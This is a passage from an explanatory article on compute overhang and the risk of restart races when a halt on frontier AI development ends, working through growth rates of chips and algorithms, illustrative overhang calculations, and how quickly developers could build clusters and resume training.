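# Compute overhang and restart races when a halt on AI development ends

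## What a halt on AI development is and why its end is thought dangerous

A halt on AI development is a binding or voluntary stop on building AI systems beyond a stated level. Governments could impose one by law or treaty, and companies could agree on one among themselves. A single company can also pause part of its own work, as OpenAI did for two weeks in August 2026, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*.

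Most of the dispute over halts on AI development concerns whether rival firms and states would agree to one and keep to it, but people also disagree about what would happen when it ended. While the largest projects are stopped, chip makers keep making better chips and researchers keep finding better methods, so developers may advance suddenly when the halt ends instead of continuing from where they stopped. If the end date is known in advance, every developer can spend the halt preparing to be first. Some people conclude that ending a halt would bring back the original danger in a worse form. Whether they are right depends on several claims, and on the meaning of some terms that writers on the subject use loosely.

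### Compute and effective compute

Developers train an AI model by running a program that feeds the model enormous amounts of data and adjusts its billions of internal numbers until its outputs improve. A training run is one such process from start to finish. Compute is the computing work used to train a model or, later, to run it for users. Researchers count it in FLOP (floating-point operations), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was one in March 2023, and its GPT-6 Astra is one in October 2026.

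Two developers who use the same amount of compute can get models of different quality because their methods differ. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of compute yields, and it rises as methods improve. Transformer, a publication on AI, attributes surprising gains in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and in the American company Anthropic's Haiku model to smarter use of limited compute.

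Effective compute is compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Suppose the largest training run before a halt used 10^26 FLOP, and that over a two-year halt algorithmic efficiency and the compute a developer could put into one run each grow fourfold. (These are round figures for illustration, not estimates.) When the halt ends, the developer could use 4 × 10^26 FLOP, which with the better methods would be equivalent to 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP at the old efficiency, sixteen times the earlier record. Capability would rise more slowly than effective compute because, as ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out, each step up in capability takes multiplicatively more compute. If one step took a tenfold increase, the sixteenfold increase would be enough for about 1.2 steps.

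### What a halt can stop

The best-known proposal for a halt is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology. It asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and said it was not calling for a pause on AI development in general. Under a halt like this, people can keep using existing systems such as ChatGPT, as 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) explains. Researchers can also keep testing ideas on smaller models, and chip makers can keep making chips.

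A halt on AI development has to define what it forbids, usually by setting a limit on compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) distinguishes a cap on the total operations a developer may use from a cap on the capacity of the hardware it may hold. The paper catalogues past improvements in AI methods and counts how many needed less compute than a given cap would allow. On that count, compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. A halt that covers only the largest runs would therefore probably leave algorithmic efficiency, one of the two factors in effective compute, growing at close to its old rate. If chip production continued, the other factor, physical compute, would grow as well.

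A wider halt would also cover capability research. According to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the most pessimistic writers on AI risk, want nations to enforce a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. Work on algorithms that needs little hardware would be much harder for an inspector to find than a data centre.

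Other proposals would restrict chips. In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers published a plan for what they call a hardwired pause. Two of them, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, explained it in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Factories would stop making chips that can train new frontier models and instead make inference-only chips, which can run existing models but lack the operations that efficient training requires. The halt might last ten years. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, by members of the same group, adds that states would phase out the older training-capable chips so that nobody could use them in a renewed race.

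Delaying a model's release, which people often discuss alongside these measures, does not halt development. While a company holds back a finished model for extra safety tests, the company's capabilities keep growing internally.

### How a halt ends

An expiry is an end on a date fixed in advance. The 2023 letter called for a pause of "at least 6 months", which sets a minimum length but no end date, though people often read it as proposing an expiry.

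A halt can instead end when a condition is met. The Future of Life Institute's later Statement on Superintelligence (2025) calls for a ban on developing superintelligence that would last at least until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely and controllably, and strong public support. Such a halt has no end date to prepare for, at least until the condition is close to being met. Its weakness is that the condition can be vague, a problem Bostrom raises about rules that would allow development once a system meets safety standards. He writes that such rules may be better in theory than an outright ban, but that in practice it could be hard to write sensible criteria precisely enough.

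A halt can also collapse. *Cruxes for overhang* (Zach Stein-Perlman, 2023), published by AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, lists some ways a ceiling on training compute could vanish suddenly. The ceiling could expire without being renewed, or a condition for lifting it could be met. A government could also change its mind after a "Sputnik moment", a sudden fright about a foreign rival's progress, or a court could strike the policy down. On Bostrom's account, a halt that one leading company keeps on its own lasts only until a competitor catches up.

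The longer a halt lasts, the less time a follower may need to catch up with the leader if the halt collapses. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leader and a follower who both respect a pause while compute keeps growing. The follower is assumed to need 12 months to catch up at the start, and after 24 months of full compliance it would need 5.74. That figure rises only to 5.80 if the period of rapid progress is assumed to last 36 months at full speed instead of 18. These numbers come from a calibrated model, not from observation, but growth in compute would be expected to shorten the catch-up time.

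All of this assumes that a halt ends completely, which may not happen. Jeffrey Heninger, in AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), argues that governments seldom repeal a ban completely. The coalition that won the ban still exists as the end date approaches, and the industry that opposed it has probably lost money and influence in the meantime. When a ban does end, other rules tend to replace it. Scientists stopped all experiments with recombinant DNA (genetic material joined from different organisms) in 1974, and after the Asilomar conference of 1975 they replaced the total ban with strict guidelines. A deliberate version of this for AI is graduated relaxation, which lifts a halt in steps that each allow a limited increase.

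### Two meanings of "overhang"

In its older sense, an overhang concerns how many copies of an AI system could be run, and it can arise without a halt. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines it as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time somebody develops the software. Owners could then switch existing machines to the first powerful system, so many more would follow almost at once. If the software came first, while the hardware was still expensive, the first system would stay rare for a while.

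In the debate about halts, "overhang" has a different meaning. For Stein-Perlman, its size depends on how much the leading labs could raise capabilities in a short time once they were allowed to, mainly through bigger training runs. He suggests measuring it in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of training compute. More exactly, a compute overhang is the gap between the effective compute developers could use immediately if allowed and the amount they used in the largest run so far. In the example above, the gap was a factor of sixteen, or 1.2 orders of magnitude.

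If chips pile up during a halt, overhang grows in both senses, leaving more unused compute for training and more machines that could run a newly trained model.

### The argument in premises

Heninger states the worry with a simple case. Suppose a policy banned all progress in AI capabilities everywhere for five years, then ended completely. Hardware would have kept improving. Developers could at once train with far more compute than before, and capabilities would shoot up until they returned to the old trend. With the known end date added, the whole argument has five parts:

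1. The inputs keep growing during the halt. Chips improve and multiply, and researchers find better methods, even while nobody trains a larger model. ("What accumulates while development is halted" tests this.)
2. Developers can use what has accumulated quickly. The result is catch-up: progress faster than the earlier trend, as they use up the overhang. ("How quickly developers could use what has accumulated" tests this.)
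3. Sudden progress is more dangerous than gradual progress over the same distance. ("Whether fast catch-up is more dangerous than steady progress" tests this, and "A slowdown that keeps adding chips" follows one dispute in which it is central.)
4. A date known in advance lets every actor prepare, which produces a restart race: competition to be first and fastest when the halt ends, including preparation made while it is in force. ("Why a known end date invites preparation to race" tests this, and "What happened when nuclear limits ended" looks for a precedent.)
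5. So the end of a halt may leave the world worse off than no halt would have.

Each of these claims could be false even if the others are true. Heninger doubts that inputs would keep growing during a halt, because AI is one of the main markets for advanced chips and a halt would shrink the demand that pays for better ones. Stein-Perlman contrasts two simplified pictures of how quickly labs would use the inputs afterward. In one, labs return to an underlying curve of progress as soon as they are free to, so a two-year halt ends with a two-year jump. In the other, progress resumes at its old rate, so a two-year halt makes everything two years late. He thinks the truth lies somewhere between and does not claim to know where. The difference also matters to a leading lab that pauses alone, because in the second picture it loses its lead for good.

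A halt changes two kinds of danger, which complicates the claim about sudden progress. State hazard builds up with each month the world spends with a model of a given capability, for instance because people misuse it. Step hazard builds up with each advance to a more capable model, because the new one may behave in ways nobody foresaw. A halt adds state hazard by keeping the world at one level for longer. A fast catch-up then reduces state hazard by shortening the time spent at the levels above. The steps are the same but closer together. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) assumes that step hazard per month is proportional to speed, so doubling the speed doubles the monthly hazard but halves the number of months, and the total does not change. If hazard rose more than proportionally with speed, catch-up could add risk, which the paper identifies as the overhang worry.

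Fast progress after a halt might be more dangerous because researchers would have less time with each model before the next arrived, and governments would have less time to respond. There might also be an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems do the research that improves AI, so that progress speeds itself up. A large stock of unused chips at the start might make it even faster. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* reports a warning from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, that compute left unused under an international agreement could lead to a very fast takeoff once the agreement ends.

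A halt that expires on schedule gives everyone a date to race towards. If it collapses instead, it leaves behind the same stock of chips and methods without such a date, but the collapse surprises regulators and safety researchers along with everyone else.

Even if the first four claims all hold, the conclusion could still be false, because the safety work done during a halt might outweigh the harm of a rougher ending.

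### How the argument developed

The Future of Life Institute published its letter on 22 March 2023. The signatories wanted a public, verifiable pause by all key actors, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. Labs and independent experts would use the pause to write shared safety protocols. More than 30,000 people signed, but no pause followed. Six months later, the letter's organiser, Max Tegmark, told The Guardian (2023) that executives had not stopped because they were locked in a "race to the bottom".

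That autumn, forecasters, activists and people concerned with the long-term future debated pausing AI in a series of essays, which Scott Alexander summarised in *Pause For Thought* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023). He found nobody in the debate willing to defend the letter's six-month pause as it stood. One objection was that the labs would need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway. Another was the compute overhang. He wrote that a pause might slow algorithmic progress very slightly but would not slow hardware at all, so six months of gradual gains would arrive "in one giant jump". A third was that whoever ignores the pause catches up, and the companies that care most about safety are the most likely to obey it.

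The first two objections are in tension. If labs would spend six months preparing anyway, a six-month pause delays very little, and the jump at its end is at most six months' worth of progress. The overhang argument is much stronger against a halt of five or ten years.

Alexander also reported that some participants wanted a "surgical" pause, saved for just before AI becomes dangerous and lasting no longer than the leader's lead over its rivals. Others wanted to pause until a regulator was ready, or to stop altogether. Nora Belrose opposed any pause and argued for the value of gradual progress. Matthew Barnett feared that an indefinite pause would either require ever harsher international pressure to sustain or collapse and release the overhang disastrously. Most participants agreed that a pause would have to be temporary, so the question of how it would end is hard to avoid. Alexander was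 willing to consider a surgical or a regulatory pause.

By 2026, Bostrom had listed overhang as one of fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. Others include development moving to less scrupulous actors, cheating under a treaty, and a control apparatus that pushes society towards totalitarianism. His entry on overhang covers algorithms as well as hardware, and it states a harm that Alexander's version only implies, that the world will have missed the chance to learn from living with weaker AI systems. He also mentions a more extreme case, in which the halt lasts until people can build dangerous models on consumer-grade hardware and nobody can govern them.

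The last item on Bostrom's list is close to the opposite fear, that a pause sold as brief might become a permanent ban and the benefits of advanced AI would never arrive. A fixed end date is an obvious guard against that, but it also lets every competitor know when to be ready. In Bostrom's models, which weigh the interests of people now alive, the best course is often to move quickly until artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI with human-level abilities across the board) is within reach, then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. Such a short pause leaves much less time for chips and methods to accumulate than a ten-year halt would, but it also comes when each further advance may matter most.

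## What accumulates while development is halted

How much a halt leaves behind depends on how long it lasts and on two growth rates: the growth in the compute a developer could put into one training run, and the growth in algorithmic efficiency. If both rates hold steady, then after T years

overhang = (yearly compute growth × yearly algorithmic growth)^T

If compute grows 2.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency 3-fold, effective compute grows 7.5-fold a year, and the overhang after three years is 7.5^3, or about 420. If the halt slowed algorithmic progress to 1.5-fold a year, the overhang would be 3.75^3, or about 53. These figures are illustrative, but the assumed growth rates are close to recent measurements. The gap between the two overhangs is smaller when measured in steps of capability. If each step takes a tenfold increase in effective compute, 420 is enough for 2.6 steps and 53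 for 1.7.

The formula holds only if the largest run before the halt used about as much compute as anyone could gather, and if nobody uses the better methods until the halt ends. A limit on capability would keep those methods unused. Under a limit on compute, developers could keep training models at the old record size, and each year's methods would make those models better. If methods become 3 times as efficient each year, a run of that size after three years would be equivalent to one 27 times as large with the old methods. Capabilities would rise gradually during the halt, and the jump at the end would come only from the growth in compute, a factor of 2.5^3, or about 16.

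### Which inputs keep growing

Six inputs feed the two growth rates. The table gives a rough judgement of what would happen to each under halts of increasing breadth.

| Input | Only the largest runs halted | Capability research halted too | Production of training-capable chips halted too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock of AI chips | Grows | Grows, perhaps more slowly | Training-capable stock shrinks as chips wear out |
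| Chip performance per dollar | Rises | Rises | Rises only for chips that run existing models |
| Power and data centres | Grow | Grow | Grow if demand for running models holds up |
| Algorithmic efficiency | Rises at close to the old rate | Rises slowly, through permitted or hidden work | Rises slowly, on ageing chips |
| Training data | Improves | Depends on whether the ban covers data | Depends on whether the ban covers data |
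| Money | Follows paid use of existing models | Follows paid use | Shifts to chips that only run models |

### Chips, power and money

*Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reports that chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and that the world's stock tripled during that year. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, down from about 6 in 2023. It also finds some signs of further slowing, though they are not statistically significant.

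The figure of 2.5 is for new sales, not the total stock. But when sales grow at a steady rate, the stock eventually grows at the same rate. Computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 in a year, according to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

This growth comes from better chips and more money. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar has risen about 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. The largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year. Multiplying the two (1.49 × 1.7) gives growth of about 2.5 times a year. That figure already includes better chips, so multiplying it by chip improvements would count them twice.

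The performance per dollar of AI chips rises in spurts. It grew only about 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. A six-month halt might therefore bring hardly any improvement, while a three-year halt would probably include at least one new generation. Designers would have reason to keep improving chips even if nobody could train a larger model, because customers also want cheap chips for running existing ones. However, Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) explains that chips got faster partly by doing arithmetic with less precise numbers, and that there is little room left to cut precision further.

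Chips also need electricity and buildings. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that the record power capacity of a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and the record computing capacity every seven months. Those capacities grow about 2.3 and 3.3 times a year, and the ratio between the two rates roughly matches the 40% a year by which leading chips become more energy-efficient. The largest known site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, holds about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. Since a very large data centre takes about two years to build, sites already under construction could still open during a halt on training that began tomorrow. If power fell behind, some chips would sit in warehouses, and the total stock would overstate the computing capacity a developer could use.

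Spending has grown fastest at the companies that train frontier models. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's compute spending is quadrupling each year, and OpenAI's is tripling.

For a leading developer, then, the 2.5 in the example is probably too low. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled each year in 2024 and 2025. If algorithms improved threefold a year, that rate would produce an overhang of about 1,700 after three years. Training runs have grown even faster, fivefold a year since 2020, because developers also trained for longer and used more chips at once. These rates cannot last, because a company whose compute grows faster than the world's total takes a larger share of it each year. Epoch AI gives the example of two companies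 that hold 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple theirs each year while the total triples. They would hold about 80% within five years, and after that they could grow no faster than chip production.

### Algorithms and data

Estimates of algorithmic progress vary far more than estimates of chip sales. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three similar estimates. Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, which is progress of about 2.8 times a year. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed about 4 times a year, and Gundlach and colleagues found about 3 times a year. But in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach gets only about 1.6 times a year when he holds the training data and model size constant.

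At the other extreme, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks how quickly the training compute needed to match a capability level falls after a model first reaches it. (Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.) That rate affects how many developers could reach the old frontier by the end of a halt much more than it affects how far the leaders could move beyond it.

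Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews estimates whose error bars run from 1.1× to 300× a year and gives a best guess of 10×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. Its author, who worked on some of those estimates, thinks two things may have inflated the measured rates or at least changed what they mean.

Training data would also accumulate during a halt. Developers used to train on raw web pages, but they now filter their data heavily, generate much of it with existing models and pay specialist firms for the rest. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, and one supplier, Surge AI, had revenue of more than $1 billion. A halt on large runs would not stop any of this work, and developers could use the models they already had to write training material for the next one. Epoch AI counts better data as part of software progress, so adding a separate growth rate for data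 to the formula would again count the same thing twice.

The other is scale, because some methods save more compute the larger the run. In one set of experiments, the transformer (the design behind current language models) was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. A straight extrapolation to 10^23 FLOP gives a gain of more than 20,000, though that is several orders of magnitude beyond the largest run tested. If many improvements work like this, researchers confined to small runs would measure modest gains during a halt and find larger ones when they scaled up afterwards. They would also miss some methods, because a method that helps only at scale can look worthless in a small test.

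The choice of estimate matters more to the overhang than anything else in the formula. With compute at 2.5 times a year, a three-year halt gives:

| Algorithmic growth per year | Source of the rate | Overhang after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | Illustrative slowdown | about 53 |
| 1.6× | Gundlach, data and size constant | 64 |
| 2× | Low end of Epoch AI's interval | 125 |
| 3× | Several older estimates | about 420 |
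| 10× | Epoch AI's best guess | about 15,600 |

The last row should not carry much weight, because Epoch AI's figure includes gains from better data and from scaling up, and a halt would hold back some of the gains from scale. The figure is still a reason to distrust any single number for the overhang, including 420.

### How far a cap on compute slows algorithms

Researchers need compute to test ideas, so a halt that restricts their compute could slow algorithmic progress as well. Two papers from 2025 seem to disagree about how much.

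In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Peter Barnett examined 36 improvements that Meta and DeepSeek had built into two strong open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He used the original publication on each improvement to estimate how many operations its experiments took and how much hardware they ran on. The transformer's experiments took 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 improvements took a negligible number of operations because they do the same mathematics more efficiently and need only a brief test, although that test can require thousands of chips.

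Limiting researchers to the compute that trained GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, would have ruled out about half of the 36 improvements on his list, and so would limiting them to eight H100 chips. Of the improvements whose compute use he could estimate, none took more than 3.85 × 10^23 FLOP, so a cap of 10^24 FLOP, far below a frontier training run, would have ruled out none of them.

If the improvements were all equally valuable, losing half of them would still cut progress from a factor of 3 a year to about 1.7 (the square root of 3), and the three-year overhang would fall from a factor of about 420 to about 81. But in practice some are worth much more than others. In experiments comparing the transformer with its predecessor, most of the gain came from two changes, the transformer itself and a later rebalancing of compute between the size of a model and the amount of data it sees. On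 Barnett's figures, the transformer would have fit easily under the GPT-2 cap, while the rebalancing took about 10^23 FLOP, far above it.

The count has other weaknesses, most of which Barnett lists himself. Published papers leave out failed experiments, so the true compute was higher. Researchers short of compute would waste less of it, so they may have needed less. He covers only the main phase of training, not the later stage in which developers teach a model to reason or follow instructions. He also leaves out whatever companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have kept secret.

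One trend in his data weakens his conclusion for the years ahead. The number of operations used to develop each improvement has grown about 2.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval of 1.9 to 3.4. If that continued, a typical improvement in 2028 would take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100 chips, and a cap at that level might slow progress. Researchers may simply be using whatever compute they have, but if they need it, a fixed cap would restrict them more with each year of a halt.

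Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from a theory instead of a catalogue. They want to predict the time horizon, a measure from the testing organisation METR: the length of the software tasks, in human working time, that an AI system completes half the time. They assume that the horizon depends on effective compute, and that algorithmic efficiency A improves according to

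dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

where E is the compute that goes into experiments, λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how much harder new ideas become to find as A rises. When E grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of algorithms, and halves that of the time horizon too. With OpenAI's own spending forecasts in the model, AI systems reach a one-month horizon in 2033 instead of 2029.

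The model describes slower growth in compute, not a cap, but the same equation can be solved with E constant. With β set to 1 for simplicity, efficiency then rises by the same amount each year instead of the same proportion. If efficiency had been tripling every year when the halt began, it would reach 4.3 times its starting level after three years, an average of about 1.6 times a year, instead of 27 times. The overhang would be about 67.

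Whitfill and colleagues have thin evidence that experiments drive algorithmic progress, which is the step that matters most here. They tested whether larger models in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families have proportionally longer time horizons, and found a good fit that flattens somewhat for the largest models. That supports the link between training compute and the horizon, but doesn't show whether experiments drive algorithmic progress. Their main argument that they do is that compute and the horizon both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, but the data would look the same if algorithms had improved at a fixed pace regardless of compute.

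They also assume that a lack of researchers never slows progress, so their model cannot produce an intelligence explosion without extra chips. When they add human researchers to the model and assume that staff numbers keep growing as before, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. If algorithms normally improve by a factor of 3 a year, both approaches imply that a severe restriction on research compute would reduce this to roughly 1.6 or 1.7, so the illustrative 1.5 is a reasonable figure for a strict halt. The papers disagree more about milder limits. On Barnett's count, a cap just below frontier scale would have ruled out almost no algorithmic innovations, whereas in the other model anything that slows the growth of experimental compute slows algorithmic progress. A ban on only the largest training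 runs might not slow that growth, and could even free chips for experiments, since Whitfill and colleagues put training at about a tenth of a developer's research compute in one of their calculations. For that kind of halt, a factor of 3 a year is a better guess than 1.5.

### What shrinks the stock and what sustains it

AI chips last several years, though people dispute how long. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* doesn't subtract retired chips from its totals because they make little difference while sales grow so fast. With sales multiplying by 2.5 each year, chips sold in the last two years make up 84% of all the computing power ever sold, and chips more than four years old make up under 3%.

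Wear would matter much more if chip production stopped. If chips lasted six years, for example, 84% of the stock would still work four years into the halt, and none would work after six. Most of the old stock would survive a short halt, but very little would survive a ten-year one.

Chips usually leave frontier training well before they break, because newer chips do more work per dollar and per watt. The median time from a leading chip's release to the last frontier model trained on it is 3.9 years. If nobody made newer chips, developers would have less reason to retire old ones and might keep them in frontier use until they failed.

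Investment is harder to predict. Heninger expects a halt to shrink demand for chips, but Epoch AI's estimates suggest that the direct loss would be modest. The five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025, and OpenAI used 10% to 15%. Smaller AI companies, image and video generation, and social media recommendation systems probably account for much of the rest.

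The indirect loss could be larger. Cloud companies now put most of their operating profits into data centres, partly because they expect models to keep improving, and Epoch AI sees no guarantee that spending will keep growing quickly after 2026 even without a halt. But the stock of computing power would keep growing for some time even if spending did not. When the stock grows 2.5 times a year, chips sold in the last year make up 60% of it. If spending then froze at that year's level while performance per dollar kept rising 49% a year, the stock would still be 5.2 times as large after three years, compared with 15.6 times on the old trend. If spending halved at once, the stock would be about 3.1 times as large. If algorithmic efficiency also tripled each year, the overhang after three years would be about 140 times with frozen spending and 84 times with halved spending. A fall in investment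 would therefore shrink the overhang considerably but not come close to removing it.

People disagree about what caused the recent chip shortage. If chip and memory makers expanded more slowly than customers wanted because they were cautious, they would probably expand even less once their most ambitious customers stopped training larger models. If they expanded slowly because factories and machinery take years to build, other waiting buyers would keep the factories busy. The second explanation fits what is known of the supply chain somewhat better. One company in Taiwan makes nearly all leading AI chips, three companies make most of the specialized memory they need, and output can grow only as fast as the slowest of these companies.

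The queue exists because people pay to use existing models. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion to more than $40 billion in the year to August 2026 (You and Bye, *An update on AI's most important number*, 2026), and Anthropic's more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for model output is growing much faster than supply, and Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* concludes that a shortage is probably near. A halt that let companies keep selling access to their current models would leave most of this demand in place, at least at first. Some of it depends on each new model being better than the last, and nobody knows how much would remain after five years with the same models.

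Staff may leave too. If a halt stopped only the largest runs, researchers would still have work, and some might move from training models to finding better methods. A ban on capability research would push many of them into other fields, and fewer students would enter this one. Whitfill and colleagues use an estimate that researchers count about twice as much as compute in producing new algorithms at OpenAI, where the number of staff had been growing by a factor of 1.6 a year. On those figures, staff growth alone multiplies algorithmic efficiency by about 1.35 a year, and that gain would gradually disappear if hiring stopped. AI systems might make up for some of the missing people. Epoch AI reports that spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers has recently been doubling about every month, and researchers could keep using those agents under a halt that covered only new models.

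Serving paying customers also limits how many of the accumulated chips a developer could switch to training. Chips that run models for customers during the halt count towards the overhang, but their owner would have to divert them from those customers to use them for a larger training run.

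## How quickly developers could use what has accumulated

Developers can turn unused chips and untried methods into a better model only by training one, which takes time. How long that takes determines whether capabilities jump when a halt ends or just start rising again.

### Two simple models of a restart

Stein-Perlman's essay for AI Impacts describes two models of a restart, which differ in what limits labs. In the snap-back model, only the available chips and methods limit them, so labs catch up to the earlier trend line once the halt ends. In the resumption model, each advance depends on the one before it, so progress continues at its old rate from where it stopped.

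The table applies both models to a three-year halt, with effective compute normally growing 7.5-fold a year, as in the example above. Each tenfold increase counts as one step of capability, so normal growth is about 0.9 steps a year. The last column falls between the two models, with developers returning to the old trend two years after the halt ends.

| Years since the halt began | No halt | Snap-back | Resumption | Two-year catch-up |
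|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (halt ends) | 2.6 steps | 0, then 2.6 at once | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 1.8 | 4.4 |
| 6 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 5.3 |

If a halt lasts T years and developers regain the trend C years after it ends, they cover T + C years of ordinary progress in C years. Their average pace during the catch-up is therefore

(T + C) / C

times the old pace. After a three-year halt, a two-year catch-up means progress at 2.5 times the old pace, and a six-month catch-up means seven times. If catch-up took ten years, the pace would be only 1.3 times the old one, which people might hardly notice. Snap-back is the extreme case in which C is zero, and in the resumption model developers never regain the trend at all.

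Stein-Perlman thinks the truth lies somewhere between the two models. He rejects a full snap-back mainly because labs learn by doing, and argues that a training run of 10^28 FLOP would go better if the lab had done one of 10^27 FLOP a year earlier. He also says AI progress feeds itself, because better models speed up research, earn revenue, attract investors and talented staff, and produce data that helps train their successors. A halt interrupts this feedback, so labs come out of it with less research, money, staff and data than they would otherwise have had. Frightening new capabilities could also provoke a backlash that slows AI down, but he thinks the feedback helps progress on balance.

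He asks how much weaker than GPT-4 a model would have been if somebody had spent GPT-4's compute on it in 2018. If it would not have been much weaker, compute is nearly all that labs need, and they could use an overhang quickly. But researchers in 2018 lacked both better methods and experience with large runs, and the thought experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two. If a halt covered only the largest runs, researchers would keep finding better methods and would miss only what larger runs would have taught them.

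The same distinction applies to every bottleneck after a restart. Developers can build power stations during a halt, because construction takes as long whether or not anyone is training a larger model. They cannot gain experience with training runs that the rules forbid.

### Building and wiring clusters

A 2025 analysis by Epoch AI estimates lead times, meaning the time between planning a project to build a new model and deploying that model. They grow with the amount of money a lab puts into compute:

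| What the lab has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | About zero |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | About 2 years |
| Build a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

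A lab can rent hundreds or a few thousand chips from a cloud company within days. Tens of thousands require negotiations and a place in the delivery queue, and hundreds of thousands often require a new building. Beyond that, the lab needs its own power supply, and at the largest scales existing factories cannot make enough chips. Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the wait.

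After a data center's roof is complete, developers still have to fit out the interior, install racks of chips and connect the network. Epoch AI allows 150 days for this work when it estimates opening dates from satellite images. At the large sites that Epoch AI tracks, the time from the start of construction to operation ranges from just over a year to about 3.6 years, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). Elon Musk's company xAI built its first Colossus cluster, with more than 100,000 chips, in 122 days.

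Exceptions like Colossus show how far lead times can shrink when a company has money and is in a hurry. In 2025, Epoch AI expected Meta to finish its Hyperion site in late 2029 or 2030. Epoch's more recent forecast is that Hyperion will hold 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. In 2025, Epoch also took OpenAI's spending on compute to be growing 2.2-fold a year and expected longer lead times to slow that growth, but by late 2026 the spending was tripling each year. Lead times still constrain developers, but the estimates in the table are probably somewhat long for a developer racing to be first.

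Developers can work through most of these lead times during a halt. If the rules stop only large training runs, construction can continue, and two or three years is enough for everything in the table except a new chip factory. If the rules stop production of training-capable chips, developers could still put up buildings and power plants, but the wait for chips would start only when the halt ended.

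Developers could also make their first new run larger without waiting for construction, because they use only a small part of their compute for final training runs, the ones that produce released models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which 9.6% went to final runs. They put the share at 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, both Chinese companies. A company in OpenAI's position could make its final runs about five times as large by giving them half of its research compute, without buying more chips. It could also rent or buy capacity from others, since Epoch AI finds that the frontier labs use less than half of the world's AI compute.

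Chips scattered across the world are harder to use in one training run than chips in one place. OpenAI met this problem with GPT-4.5, a model it released in 2025. According to the notes *GPT-4.5*, the company's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, said that no single cluster had enough compute, so his team had to change its software to train across several. If companies add compute during a halt mainly to serve customers, much of it might be spread out in the same way.

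### The length of a training run

Even with the chips installed and connected, a large training run takes months. A member of Epoch AI's staff, commenting on *Empirical Evidence Against the Longest Training Run*, wrote that recent large runs take up to 90 days. The length of runs has grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020, and Epoch AI estimates that runs much longer than nine months make no economic sense.

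That limit follows from the speed at which chips and methods improve. Suppose a developer wants the best model it can have by date D and trains for L years, using the chips and methods available on the day it starts. If the two together improve at a continuous rate g, the effective compute of the finished run is proportional to

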